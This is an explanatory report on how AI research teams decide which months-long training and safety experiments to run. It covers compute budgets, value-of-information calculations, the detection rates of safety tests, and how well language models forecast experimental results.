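# How research teams choose experiments when each one costs months

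## What is scarce and what has to be chosen

Experiment selection is the part of AI research in which a team decides which of its proposed experiments to run. Most teams can think of far more experiments than they can run. The choice matters much more when an experiment fills the hardware for two months than when it finishes overnight, because a long experiment displaces others and nobody finds out what those would have shown. A *candidate* is a proposed experiment to which the team has not yet committed resources. A team's *budget* is the computing power, calendar time and staff time it has for a planning period.

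A language model is a large set of numbers (parameters) that a computer adjusts step by step, first until the model predicts text well (pretraining) and then until it follows instructions and solves problems (post-training). In a training experiment, researchers change something in that process, such as the mix of data or the size of each adjustment, and compare the resulting model with one trained without the change. In a safety experiment, they test whether a model behaves dangerously or whether some measure improves its behavior. The two kinds overlap. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to see whether text about AI in the training data affects how well the models behave. Other safety experiments involve only tests on a finished model.

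### Why one experiment can take months

Experiments take months partly because training itself is slow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a timetable for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s (Nvidia graphics processors, or GPUs, the kind of chip used for most such training). Pretraining and two shorter stages after it took about 47 days, including crashes and restarts, and post-training took roughly nine more. One post-training stage should have taken 18 hours but took several days because the cluster was unstable, and the last stage lost at least a day out of five for similar reasons. The 56 days exclude the longer work of developing the recipe, which the team did on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Training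 runs at the frontier take longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks how AI companies use computing, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Jobs also have to wait in a queue. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports that, over ten days on one shared cluster, jobs that needed one GPU waited a median of nearly two hours, and jobs that needed several waited a median of two days. The exact figures won't carry over to other clusters. Overall utilisation was only 29% during that period, so a long queue doesn't prove that the hardware is full.

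Evaluation takes longer than outsiders usually expect, particularly for agents that work through a task in many steps. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that testing 9 models on 9 sets of tasks for one public leaderboard cost about $40,000, more than the roughly $35,000 it cost to train one of the models in *Alignment Pretraining* from start to finish. Safety testers also face deadlines that other people set. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, where they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

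Some experiments are slow because they depend on people, and more chips would not speed them up. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of whether access to AI models helps beginners with laboratory work. The researchers recruited and trained 153 participants, randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models, and ran 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The paper came out in February 2026, about half a year after the last session.

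### Where the computing goes

At the companies with usable figures, the long run that produces the next model accounts for less than half of research computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Roughly a tenth of that, about $500 million, went to final training runs, the ones that directly produced the models OpenAI released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same calculation for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, used a more direct measure, counting the GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) behind the Olmo 3 models.

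| Developer | Period or project | Research computing | Share in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 17.8% |

The company figures are uncertain. OpenAI's total comes from documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to guess how many years the company spread part of the cost over. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million; without that family of models, the share drops to about 12%. The figures also measure dollars rather than calculations performed, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Besides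 experiments, the spending outside the final runs includes generating artificial training data and models that the companies never released.

The Olmo 3 count resolves most of these worries, at least for one project. Morrison and colleagues measured the hours directly and left out data generation. Development, which includes trial settings, comparisons of data mixtures and failed runs, still took 82.2% of the total. The share was 68.5% in pretraining, where the final runs are huge, and 97.5% in the next stage, where the team tried many data recipes. The same group had put development at about half the total for an earlier set of models with fewer training stages.

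There is no sign of a reversal in more recent figures. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2025, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that other laboratories also spend more on research and experiments than on final runs. So decisions about which experiments to run probably control several times as much computing as goes into the final runs that get the publicity.

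### Computing, calendar time and attention

A team can run short of three different things, and having plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another.

Total computing power is the easiest scarce resource to count. Researchers disagree about whether it is the main limit on overall AI progress, but it plainly limits a single team with a fixed cluster.

Calendar time is a separate constraint from total computing, as two safety-training studies show. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU-hours, which is a little over three days if all 256 of the researchers' chips work on one model. The models in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) were much smaller, at about 5,000 GPU-hours each, but each took six to seven days because it was trained on only 32 chips. Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point, because the steps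 have to happen in order. In the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3, where the model learns from its own attempts at problems, Morrison and colleagues found that the chips doing the learning sat idle about 75% of the time while other chips finished generating the attempts.

Calendar time limits the number of rounds of learning. If each result takes two months, a team gets three rounds in half a year, however many chips it owns.

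Attention is the hours competent people spend designing runs, watching them, and working out what the results mean. Epoch AI estimated that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Some of the work is unglamorous, and Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) mentions debugging the data pipeline at two in the morning. Some of it is supervision. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster used for a project to build a medical language model, where cancelled jobs accounted for 73.5% of the time that jobs held GPUs. Much of this was deliberate. Practitioners commonly set a generous maximum length, watch the curves, and stop the job when it has converged or is going nowhere. This requires someone to watch, and a person can follow only so many runs properly.

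### Side by side or one after another

Three runs side by side use the same amount of computing as three runs one after another, and they finish in a third of the time. But the team may learn much less from them, because it has to choose all three before seeing any results.

For example, a team might want to find the smallest dose of safety data that works in a training mix. It has eight doses to choose from, and it assumes that at least one works and that every dose larger than a working one works too. Each run tests one dose. If the team does three runs one after another, the first tests dose 4 and cuts the possible answers from eight to four, the second cuts them to two, and the third leaves one. If it does all three at the same time, the best it can do is test doses 2, 4 and 6, which leaves two possible answers. It would need seven simultaneous runs to be sure of the answer. In general,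 *k* sequential runs can distinguish 2<sup>k</sup> possibilities, while *k* simultaneous runs can distinguish only *k* + 1.

Real results are noisier than this, and running experiments in sequence only helps if each result changes what the team tries next. When it wouldn't, the team learns just as much by running them simultaneously. The Olmo 3 team tested four learning rates (the size of each adjustment) at once, on 256 chips each, for 36 hours. It already had the four values and only wanted to find the best one. Simultaneous runs also suit a team with a fixed release date, or one whose jobs wouldn't run much faster on more chips. But a team that fills its cluster with simultaneous runs out of habit, because idle chips look wasteful, gets fewer chances to use one result to choose the next experiment.

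### A team with sixteen candidates

This report uses the same example throughout. A safety-training team has 16 candidates, each a different change to training that might make its model behave more safely. A *full run*, an experiment large enough that the team would act on its result, takes two months. The hardware can handle only one at a time, so the team can do three in half a year. The team can also do a *pilot*, a smaller or shorter version of a full run, to learn whether the full run is worth doing. A pilot takes one week, about an eighth of the time.

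The pilots and the full runs share the same 26 weeks. If the team pilots all 16 candidates one by one, that takes 16 weeks and leaves time for only one full run. Piloting eight leaves time for two. With no pilots, the team can do three full runs, but has to choose them on judgement alone from 560 possible sets of three. Larger organisations face the same problem with longer lists. OpenAI, for example, has ranked about 300 projects.

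An eighth is a large share for a pilot. In *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose the mix of training data, the small trial models took between 0.2 and 2.6 GPU-hours each, compared with 1,700 for one run of the largest model, so the researchers could run thousands of them. Pilots that small work only if what the team wants to measure appears in a small model, and often it doesn't. Ettinger and colleagues point out that small models can score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, in which case their scores give no basis for comparison. A safety team may well have the same problem with behaviour that appears only in capable models.

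The later arguments use a few statistical terms. Suppose the team's current model gives an unsafe answer in 30% of tests, and the team scores a candidate by how many percentage points it cuts from that rate.

A *prior* is the team's belief about a result before the run, put into numbers. For candidate A, the team thinks there is a 50% chance of taking off 4 points and a 50% chance of taking off nothing. The *expected value* is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 points. Candidate B has a 10% chance of taking off 20 points and a 90% chance of taking off nothing, so its expected value is also 2 points.

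A and B differ in their *standard deviation*, a measure of how far results typically fall from their average (the square root of the average squared distance). It is 2 points for A and 6 for B. Ranking by expected value alone would tie them, even though the team is far less sure about B, and its result could land much further from what they expect.

*Run-to-run noise* is the spread in results when a team repeats an experiment with a different random seed, the number that sets the model's random starting point and the order of its data. If the standard deviation of the results is 1 point, the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is about 1.4 points (the square root of 2). So a candidate that beats the current recipe by 1 point in one run may be no better.

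*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). If the correlation between pilot results and full-run results is 0.7, its square, called *forecast accuracy* or R², is 0.49, which means the pilots account for about half of the variation in the full-run results. Candidates can also be correlated with each other. Two that rest on the same assumption will tend to fail together, so running both is a poor use of two of three slots.

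Before the first full run starts, the team has five questions to answer:

1. What is a result worth? If the team would train its next model the same way whatever the run showed, two months is a high price for it.
2. What will the result probably be? The team needs a prior for all 16 candidates, including the ones nobody is excited about.
3. What is wrong with the plan? A flaw in the safety test costs an afternoon to fix before launch and a third of the half-year to discover afterwards.
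4. What should it test first? This covers which candidates get a pilot, and in what order.
5. Which set should it fund? The three candidates that look best one at a time may not be the best three to run together.

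## Working out what a result would be worth

A result has practical value to a team only if it could change what the team does next. Doctors use the same rule when they order tests. A commenter on Vaniver's LessWrong post *Value of Information* describes an elderly woman with classic symptoms of cancer. Her hospital didn't run a simple test for it because the doctors would have treated another condition first whatever the test showed.

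*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) shows how to calculate what an experiment is worth before running it. The decision maker lists the available actions, the possible states of the world, the available experiments and their possible results, then assigns a value to each consequence and a probability to each state and result. For each possible result of an experiment, they find the action with the highest expected payoff. They then average these payoffs, weighting each by the probability of its result. The experiment is worth the difference between this average and the highest payoff they can expect from acting now.

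In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard asked how much a construction company should pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid for a contract. He began with a clairvoyant who is never wrong. The company should pay no real source of the same information more than it would pay the clairvoyant.

In symbols, let *a* be an action, *θ* the unknown fact, and U(*a*, *θ*) the payoff. E means an average over the team's prior, and max means the best available choice. The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is

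EVPI = E<sub>θ</sub>[max<sub>a</sub> U(*a*, *θ*)] − max<sub>a</sub> E<sub>θ</sub>[U(*a*, *θ*)]

For a real experiment with an uncertain result *z*, the *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) is

EVSI = E<sub>z</sub>[max<sub>a</sub> E(U(*a*, *θ*) | *z*)] − max<sub>a</sub> E<sub>θ</sub>[U(*a*, *θ*)]

The vertical bar means "given". Both formulas subtract the same thing, which is what the team would get by choosing today.

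The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is much easier to calculate than the value of an imperfect run, so it makes a good first screen. If perfect knowledge would be worth less than a run costs, the team doesn't need to work out how accurate the run would be. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size*, a paper on trials of alcohol interventions for HIV patients in East Africa, treats a positive EVPI as a necessary condition for a new trial.

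### The data-filter decision

Suppose a team has to decide whether to use a training-data filter for its next model. The team thinks the filter has a 0.4 probability of working. Adopting the filter is worth +100 if it works and −60 if it doesn't, because a useless filter throws away good data. Not adopting it is worth 0.

If the team adopts the filter now, it can expect 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60 = 4 points. That is slightly better than not adopting it, so without more information the team would go ahead. With perfect information, it would adopt the filter only when it works, and could expect 0.4 × 100 = 40 points. Perfect information is therefore worth 40 − 4 = 36 points.

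Now suppose a full run gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the filter works. The chance that the filter works and passes is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the chance that it doesn't work but passes anyway is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If the team adopts the filter only after a pass, it can expect 0.32 × 100 − 0.12 × 60 = 24.8. The full run is therefore worth 24.8 − 4 = 20.8.

By the same steps, a pilot that is right 65% of the time gives 0.26 × 100 − 0.21 × 60 = 13.4, so it is worth 9.4. That is nearly half the value of the full run in an eighth of the time. If the team has eight separate questions like this one, it can run eight pilots, worth about 75 in total, in the time it takes to do one full run worth about 21. This assumes the pilots are right 65% of the time, which a team can't take for granted.

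It also depends heavily on the prior. The table keeps the payoffs and accuracies fixed and changes only the probability that the filter works.

| Prior that the filter works | Best choice now | Perfect information | Full run (80% right) | Pilot (65% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | don't adopt | 20 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | adopt | 36 | 20.8 | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | adopt | 30 | 14 | 2 |
| 0.6 | adopt | 24 | 7.2 | 0 |
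| 0.9 | adopt | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If the team starts out 90% confident in the filter, the full run has no value for the decision, even if it is well designed and its result would be surprising and publishable. A failed run would lower the team's confidence to about 69%, but adopting the filter makes sense at anything above 37.5%, so the team would adopt it either way.

Information is worth most when the team is nearly indifferent, which here means a prior near 0.375. The original example has a prior close to that, so it makes experiments look more valuable than they would be at priors further away. A pilot has value only for priors between about 0.24 and 0.53, while the full run has value between 0.13 and 0.71. If the team already leans towards a filter, with a prior of 0.6, eight pilots on eight such questions would be worth nothing, and one full run would be worth 7.2.

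A pilot also has to reach a certain accuracy before it is worth anything. With the prior at 0.4, a pilot that is right 52% of the time is worth nothing, because even a failed pilot would leave the team slightly in favour of adopting. Above about 53%, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.76 points of value. Economists have long known about this pattern. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, credits Radner and Stiglitz (1984) with pointing out that the value of information may not show diminishing returns, although this depends on how one measures the amount of information. A team that keeps shrinking its pilots to save money may fall below the threshold without noticing.

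Large studies tend to have the opposite problem. *Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone for the Prevention of Infections*, a study of treatments for elderly stroke patients, estimates that perfect information would be worth 8,959 euros per person. It estimates that a new trial would be worth between 1,697 and 7,549 euros per person, with diminishing returns as the trial gets larger.

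Real results are rarely a simple yes or no. Another comment under Vaniver's post derives an approximation for results that follow a bell curve. If the team is indifferent between two options, perfect information about the difference is worth about 0.4 standard deviations of that difference. If one option leads by a full standard deviation, the information is worth only about 0.08 standard deviations. Suppose the team expects each of two training changes to gain 2 points after costs, with a standard deviation of 2 points for the first and 6 for the second. Perfect information is then worth about 0.17 points for the first change and about 1.5 for the second.

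### Value for each week of hardware

Raiffa and Schlaifer subtracted the cost of an experiment from its value and called the difference the net gain of sampling. Both must be in the same unit, but it needn't be money. They suggested that hours spent on research could serve.

A team with a fixed budget can often avoid this conversion. It has already committed the 26 weeks and only has to decide how to use them, so it can rank candidates by value per week. The full run on the filter gives 20.8 ÷ 8 = 2.6 points per week, and the pilot gives 9.4. The team should divide by whatever it will run out of first. If a study needs few chips but two months of work from the only person who understands the safety test, the divisor should be that person's time.

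Ranking by ratio works well when each experiment is small compared with the budget, but it can fail badly when there is room for only three. Suppose eight weeks are left and the remaining candidates are a one-week pilot worth 4 and a full run worth 20.8. The pilot has the better ratio, but if the team does it first, the full run no longer fits and seven weeks go unused. With so few slots, it is safer to list the sets of experiments that fit and compare their total values. These totals are right only if the candidates inform separate decisions, since two experiments that answer the same question are worth less than the sum of their values.

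### Answers that arrive late

A result that arrives after the team has started training the next model can't help with that model. Suppose the filter's payoffs come in equal parts from three successive models. If the full run ends before the team starts training the first, it is worth 20.8. If it ends too late for the first, the team has to rely on its prior for that model, and the run is worth 13.9. If the team also changes its data so much by the third model that the result no longer applies, the run is worth only 6.9. A one-week pilot would be in time for the first two models and worth 6.3, almost as much as the full run in that last case.

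Health economists include how long a result will stay useful in their estimates of its value. *Cost-effectiveness of direct surgery versus preoperative octreotide therapy*, a study of treatments for a pituitary tumour, calculates the total value of information by multiplying the value per patient by the number of patients over the effective lifetime of the treatments. Medical researchers commonly assume that a trial's answer stays useful for ten years. An AI team that assumed ten years would badly overvalue most of its experiments. By the time the results of the novice biology trial came out, newer models had replaced the ones it tested.

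The team should count the future decisions that a result would inform. A general finding about how safety data works may influence many models, whereas a measurement of one model may stop being useful when that model is replaced. A general finding can justify a slow experiment, but only if someone can name the later decisions it would inform.

### Safety studies

The same arithmetic applies to safety experiments, but with different inputs. The possible losses are much larger than the gains, the harm is unlikely, and finding no problem may only mean that the test was weak.

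Suppose a training change would be worth 10 if it is harmless and −1,000 if it makes the model dangerous in some rare situation. The team puts the chance of danger at 2%. Shipping the change untested has an expected value of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2, so the team's best choice for now is to hold it back and get 0. Shipping would make sense only if the chance of danger fell below about 1%.

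An available test raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless changes. If it also catches 80% of dangerous ones, a clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 0.4%, so the team would ship the change and the test is worth 5.3. If it catches only half of the dangerous ones, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.1%. The team should still hold the change back, so the test is worth nothing.

Suppose instead that the team had initially put the chance of danger at 0.5%. It would have shipped by default, and the test that catches half of dangerous changes would be worth about 2, because an alarm would stop the release. A weak safety test can be worth running on a change the team already plans to ship, even if passing it wouldn't justify shipping a change the team plans to hold. People who disagree about whether a weak test is worth running may actually disagree about whether the team should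 ship without it.

Small tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 1,000, a test of 500 conversations will miss it about 61% of the time. Bringing that below 5% takes about 3,000 conversations, assuming the test conversations resemble real ones. If the situation that triggers the behaviour never comes up in the test, more conversations of the same kind won't help.

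To judge how much weight a clean result deserves, the team needs to estimate how often its test catches a real problem. It can do this by deliberately training a small model to misbehave and checking whether the test detects the problem. The estimate will probably be too high, since a planted fault is likely to be easier to find than an unintended one. Still, the check takes little effort and can show that a two-month study couldn't change anyone's mind.

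### Research with no decision attached

Many researchers would object that they are trying to learn why a model behaves as it does, not choosing between actions, and that they can't say in advance what anyone will do with the answer. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) accepts much of this objection. It notes that the standard procedure for designing an experiment begins with choosing a payoff function, but scientists typically don't have a clear idea of theirs.

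Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, had already offered a way to compare experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge. He built on Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures uncertainty by its *entropy*. If the possible answers have probabilities *p*<sub>i</sub>, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>. It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when two answers are equally likely. An experiment's expected information is the average amount by which its result lowers the entropy:

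I = H(*θ*) − E<sub>z</sub>[H(*θ* | *z*)]

This needs a prior and an estimate of the experiment's accuracy, but no payoffs.

For the data filter, a prior of 0.4 has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The full run is expected to remove 0.27 bits and the pilot 0.06. Eight pilots on eight different questions would remove about 0.51 bits in total, which is less than twice as much as one full run. When payoffs are included, the pilots' advantage is more than three to one. With a prior of 0.9, the full run had no value for the decision but is still expected to remove 0.10 bits, because Lindley's measure includes what the team learns even if it would act the same way.

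Lindley's measure counts every bit of information equally, so an experiment that settles a trivial question can score higher than one that slightly reduces uncertainty about an important one. A team that uses it still has to decide which questions matter before comparing ways of answering them. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, found no universal agreement about what counts as a valid measure of an experiment's information.

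*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains that these methods also apply when the goal is a better estimate and there is no choice between policies. Raiffa and Schlaifer treated estimation as a decision about which number to use as if it were true, with a penalty that grows with the error. A team that wants to know how quickly unsafe behaviour declines as it adds safety data can score each candidate experiment by how much it expects the result to reduce the error in its estimate.

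None of this helps if the team can't list the possible answers. Vaniver makes this point about choosing a career, where finding the options is harder than choosing between them, and concludes that the method works best after some background research. This seems right for early exploration, so it makes sense for a team to set aside part of its budget for work whose value it doesn't try to estimate. The objection is weaker for a two-month run, because by then the team has usually seen enough small results to say what it might find. If nobody can name two results that would lead to different next steps, the candidate probably isn't ready for a full run.

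### Where the numbers come from

Another objection is that a calculation like the filter example just makes guesses look rigorous. Nobody measured the 0.4, the 100 or the −60, and a researcher who wants a particular run can adjust them until that run scores highest.

Raiffa and Schlaifer replied that decisions under uncertainty are already arbitrary, and that writing down preferences and probabilities makes them less so. They complained that statisticians decided by conventional cut-offs such as the 5% level, and likened this habit to superstition about unlucky numbers. In *Value of Information*, Minelli and Baio (2015) similarly argue against choosing medical research by consensus among experts and other interested parties, because this tends to lack transparency and may give special interests too much influence. A team that chooses by discussion also relies on guesses, which nobody can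 check unless someone writes them down.

This is a good reason to write the guesses down, but writing them down doesn't make them accurate. A team can replace each number with a range and see whether the ranking changes. In the filter example, eight pilots that are right 65% of the time beat one full run for any shared prior between 0.27 and 0.50. If the prior is 0.4, the pilots are the better choice as long as they are right more than about 56% of the time. If they are right 60% of the time, they are better for priors between 0.32 and 0.44. So if the team is confident that its priors are in that range and its pilots are at least 60% accurate, it may not need to argue about the exact figures.

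Changing the payoffs can reverse the ranking. If adopting a useless filter loses 30 points instead of 60, the pilot is worth nothing, because a failed pilot would no longer stop the team from adopting the filter. The full run is still worth 6.4. The team should therefore find out how much damage a useless filter does, which might take an afternoon.

Ranges are especially useful for extreme losses. In the safety example, the team can't know that a dangerous model would cost exactly 1,000. But if the chance of danger is 2%, holding the change back is the right default for any loss above 490, which is 49 times the benefit of shipping. People who disagree about the size of the loss may find it easy to agree that it is more than 490.

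Raiffa and Schlaifer thought that people should pick the serious contenders by intuition, often drop some of those informally too, and use formal methods only where they are worth the effort. A team with 16 candidates might therefore estimate rough ranges for all of them and carefully analyze only the four or five near the cut-off.

### How health economists do it

Health economists have done these calculations for decades, so their work gives a realistic idea of the effort involved. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* (Breeze, Pidd and colleagues, 2025) valued 24 possible trials of an online programme that helps people keep weight off. The designs differed in who would take part, the number of participants (500 or 2,000) and the length of follow-up (one or two years).

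To get a prior, they sent four experts a dossier of evidence and held a four-hour workshop, where each number took roughly 60 to 90 minutes to settle. They then ran an existing model of weight, diabetes and health costs 3,000 times with different inputs on a simulated population of 50,000 people, and generated 3,000 possible results for each trial.

Twelve of the 24 designs were worth more than they cost. The best would cost about £2.6 million and bring a net gain of about £13 million over ten years. The number of people whose treatment depended on the result mattered more than the value per person. The largest and longest trial was worth about £20 per person, both for patients in a diabetes remission programme and for those in all the programmes combined. But the remission programme has only 960 eligible patients a year, compared with about 90,000 overall, so a trial for that group alone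 would lose about £2.4 million.

Enlarging a study can add more to its cost than to its value. For people leaving one kind of behavioural programme, increasing a two-year trial from 500 to 2,000 participants raised its value by about £557,000 and its cost by about £570,000. An AI team can make the same comparison when deciding whether to make a model larger or add another random seed.

Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, tested whether the calculations affect real choices. They worked with SWOG, a large American network that runs cancer trials, and calculated values for nine proposals. They offered training to about 200 members and used a model simple enough to finish between the normal review steps. The committee scored each proposal before and after seeing its estimated value.

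The scores changed for eight of the nine proposals, and so did their order, but the committee didn't switch any recommendation between approval and rejection. The proposal with the highest estimate, about $16 billion, had the worst score before the committee saw the estimate and kept that score afterwards. By their own standard, the calculations were worth nothing for those nine decisions, although the new order could have mattered if the committee had been dividing a fixed budget.

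The hardest part was getting priors, because SWOG's clinical experts struggled to say how uncertain they were about the treatments. To limit optimism, Carlson and colleagues surveyed the whole disease committee instead of only the people behind the proposal, and showed its members how earlier trials had turned out. They also developed an alternative based on how often SWOG trials had met their goals. An AI team could copy both methods if it has kept a record of its past runs.

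Even in medicine, few organisations calculate what a result would be worth. *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks*, a review of publications from 2000 to 2020, found that six of 78 studies used quantitative methods such as value of information, while 57 relied on surveys, workshops and similar approaches. A full analysis may also take more time than a team has. *Making Drug Approval Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* concludes that value-of-information analysis would have led to better and earlier decisions about emergency approval during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the comparison leaves out the time needed to build a working model.

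One much simpler version is a cut-off, which anyone can apply without building a model. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* covers small studies of how to run trials better, for example by recruiting more people. It encourages more research on a recruitment method if that research could bring in at least 4.71 extra participants per 1,000, the current median across the methods.

If the team with 16 candidates estimated a prior, a payoff and the test's accuracy for each one, it would need 48 numbers. At the weight-programme workshop's pace of an hour or more per number, that would take four people between six and nine working days. Spending that long on all 16 is hard to justify, but estimating the numbers for only the few candidates that might each take up two of the next six months would take little time by comparison.

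## Predicting results before paying for them

Every calculation in the previous section starts from a prior. A team can improve its priors without running extra experiments by forecasting results and checking the forecasts against what happens. Good forecasts help it rank candidate experiments and sometimes make a run unnecessary. In *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI systems design experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out that a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's outcome can save the computing for experiments whose outcomes are uncertain.

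A team can skip a run when the forecast is far enough from its threshold for adopting a change that the result is unlikely to fall on the other side. Suppose the safety-training team will adopt a change only if it cuts unsafe answers by at least 3 points, and the effects of such changes have a standard deviation of 4 points. If the forecasts have an R² of 0.49, their errors have a standard deviation of √0.51 × 4, or about 2.9 points. When the forecast is a 3-point increase in unsafe answers, the change has only about a 2% chance of reaching the threshold (assuming errors follow a bell curve), so the team can drop it. When the forecast is a 1-point cut, the chance is about 24%, which is too high to drop the change without a run. A forecast of a 9-point cut would justify adopting the change without a full run, unless a mistake would have severe consequences.

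A forecast that explains half the variance in results reduces the uncertainty, measured in points, by less than a third. At that accuracy, teams still need to run most candidates near the cutoff.

### Writing the forecast down

Before a run starts, each forecaster writes down the result they expect, a range they think has an 80% chance of containing the actual result, and the probability that the result will be good enough to act on. They do this separately, because people who hear a senior colleague's guess tend to drift towards it. The team can use the median as its forecast, but it should keep the individual numbers too. For example, if three people predict that a new data mix will cut unsafe answers by 1, 3 and 6 points, the team records a median of 3 and notes that the forecasters disagreed a lot.

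When the result arrives, someone adds it to the same record. After 20 forecasts, about 16 of the 80% ranges should have contained the result. If only 10 did, the ranges are too narrow and the team should widen them. A plot of predicted against actual results also shows whether the team habitually expects too much. A team that does three full runs every six months would need more than three years to make 20 forecasts, so it should also forecast its pilots and routine small tests.

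The record needs enough detail for someone else to forecast from it. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, a study from Amazon, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used records that contain the model, data and budget, the reference recipe and its score, the exact change to the code or settings, the raw measurements, the random seed, and whether the run finished. They recommend keeping experiments that brought no improvement. Without these, a forecaster would see only changes that worked.

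Forecasts are harder to check when an idea is described vaguely, because two people may implement it differently. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had two AI models implement the same 66 ideas. The results were close for 58 of them, and precise instructions gave the same result whichever model followed them. The exceptions included open-ended ideas, such as adding more data without specifying which data.

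Forecasts from language models cost little, and almost nothing compared with a two-month run. Wang and colleagues paid about $6.30 to forecast 16 candidates, roughly 5% of the cost of one typical experiment in their collection.

### How well models forecast small experiments

Bansal and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, and started from a middling solution to each. Three models proposed a total of 288 changes. Half were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it, but all had to read like sincere proposals. The same three models implemented the changes and ran each one once, for at most 15 minutes. Five models then predicted the new score from the existing code, its score and the proposed change. Dropping failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 changes to analyse.

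| Model | R² | Right direction | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The last column is not in the study, but it follows from the others (R² divided by the slope in the fourth column).

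R², the squared correlation, can be high even when every prediction is the wrong size. If a forecaster predicts gains of 1, 2 and 3 points and the actual gains are 2, 4 and 6, the R² is a perfect 1, although every prediction is half the actual gain. A team that only wants the best candidate would still choose correctly, because the predictions are in the right order. But a team that needs a gain of at least 4 points to make a change worthwhile would wrongly reject two of the three.

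*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested whether language models could judge scientific hypotheses from evidence. Three models without special training ranked the hypotheses better than chance, but their probabilities were less accurate than a constant forecast of 50%, as measured by the Brier score. This score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false).

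Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change moved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. Inflating the forecasts in response would be a mistake, because any forecaster with incomplete information will make predictions that vary less than the results do. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would predict 0.49 units of change for each actual unit, and Opus 5.5 predicted 0.61. A team knows the prediction and wants the result, so it needs the last column of the table. When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 5 points, the best estimate of the actual gain was about 4. All five models' predictions were somewhat too large in this sense, so the team should shrink them.

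The pooled figures don't show how much accuracy varied between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. Opus 5.5 predicted that a stronger penalty on large parameters would worsen the dog-breed score by 1.29 standard deviations, but it improved the score by 1. A team can't assume that an R² measured on someone else's task will hold for its own.

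Part of the remaining error may be noise, since each change was run only once. For example, if the true effects of a set of changes have a standard deviation of 2 points and noise adds a standard deviation of 1 point, even predicting every true effect exactly would give an R² of only 0.8. More thinking helped the three strongest models a little, and so did seeing the code. Opus 5.5 went from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest.

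### Choosing three of sixteen

Wang and colleagues tested almost exactly the choice that the safety-training team faces. A forecaster had to choose three experiments from each group of 16 with known results. They measured *regret*, the gap between the best result in the group and the best result among the three chosen. If the best experiment in the group gains 5 points and the best of the chosen three gains 4, the regret is 1 point.

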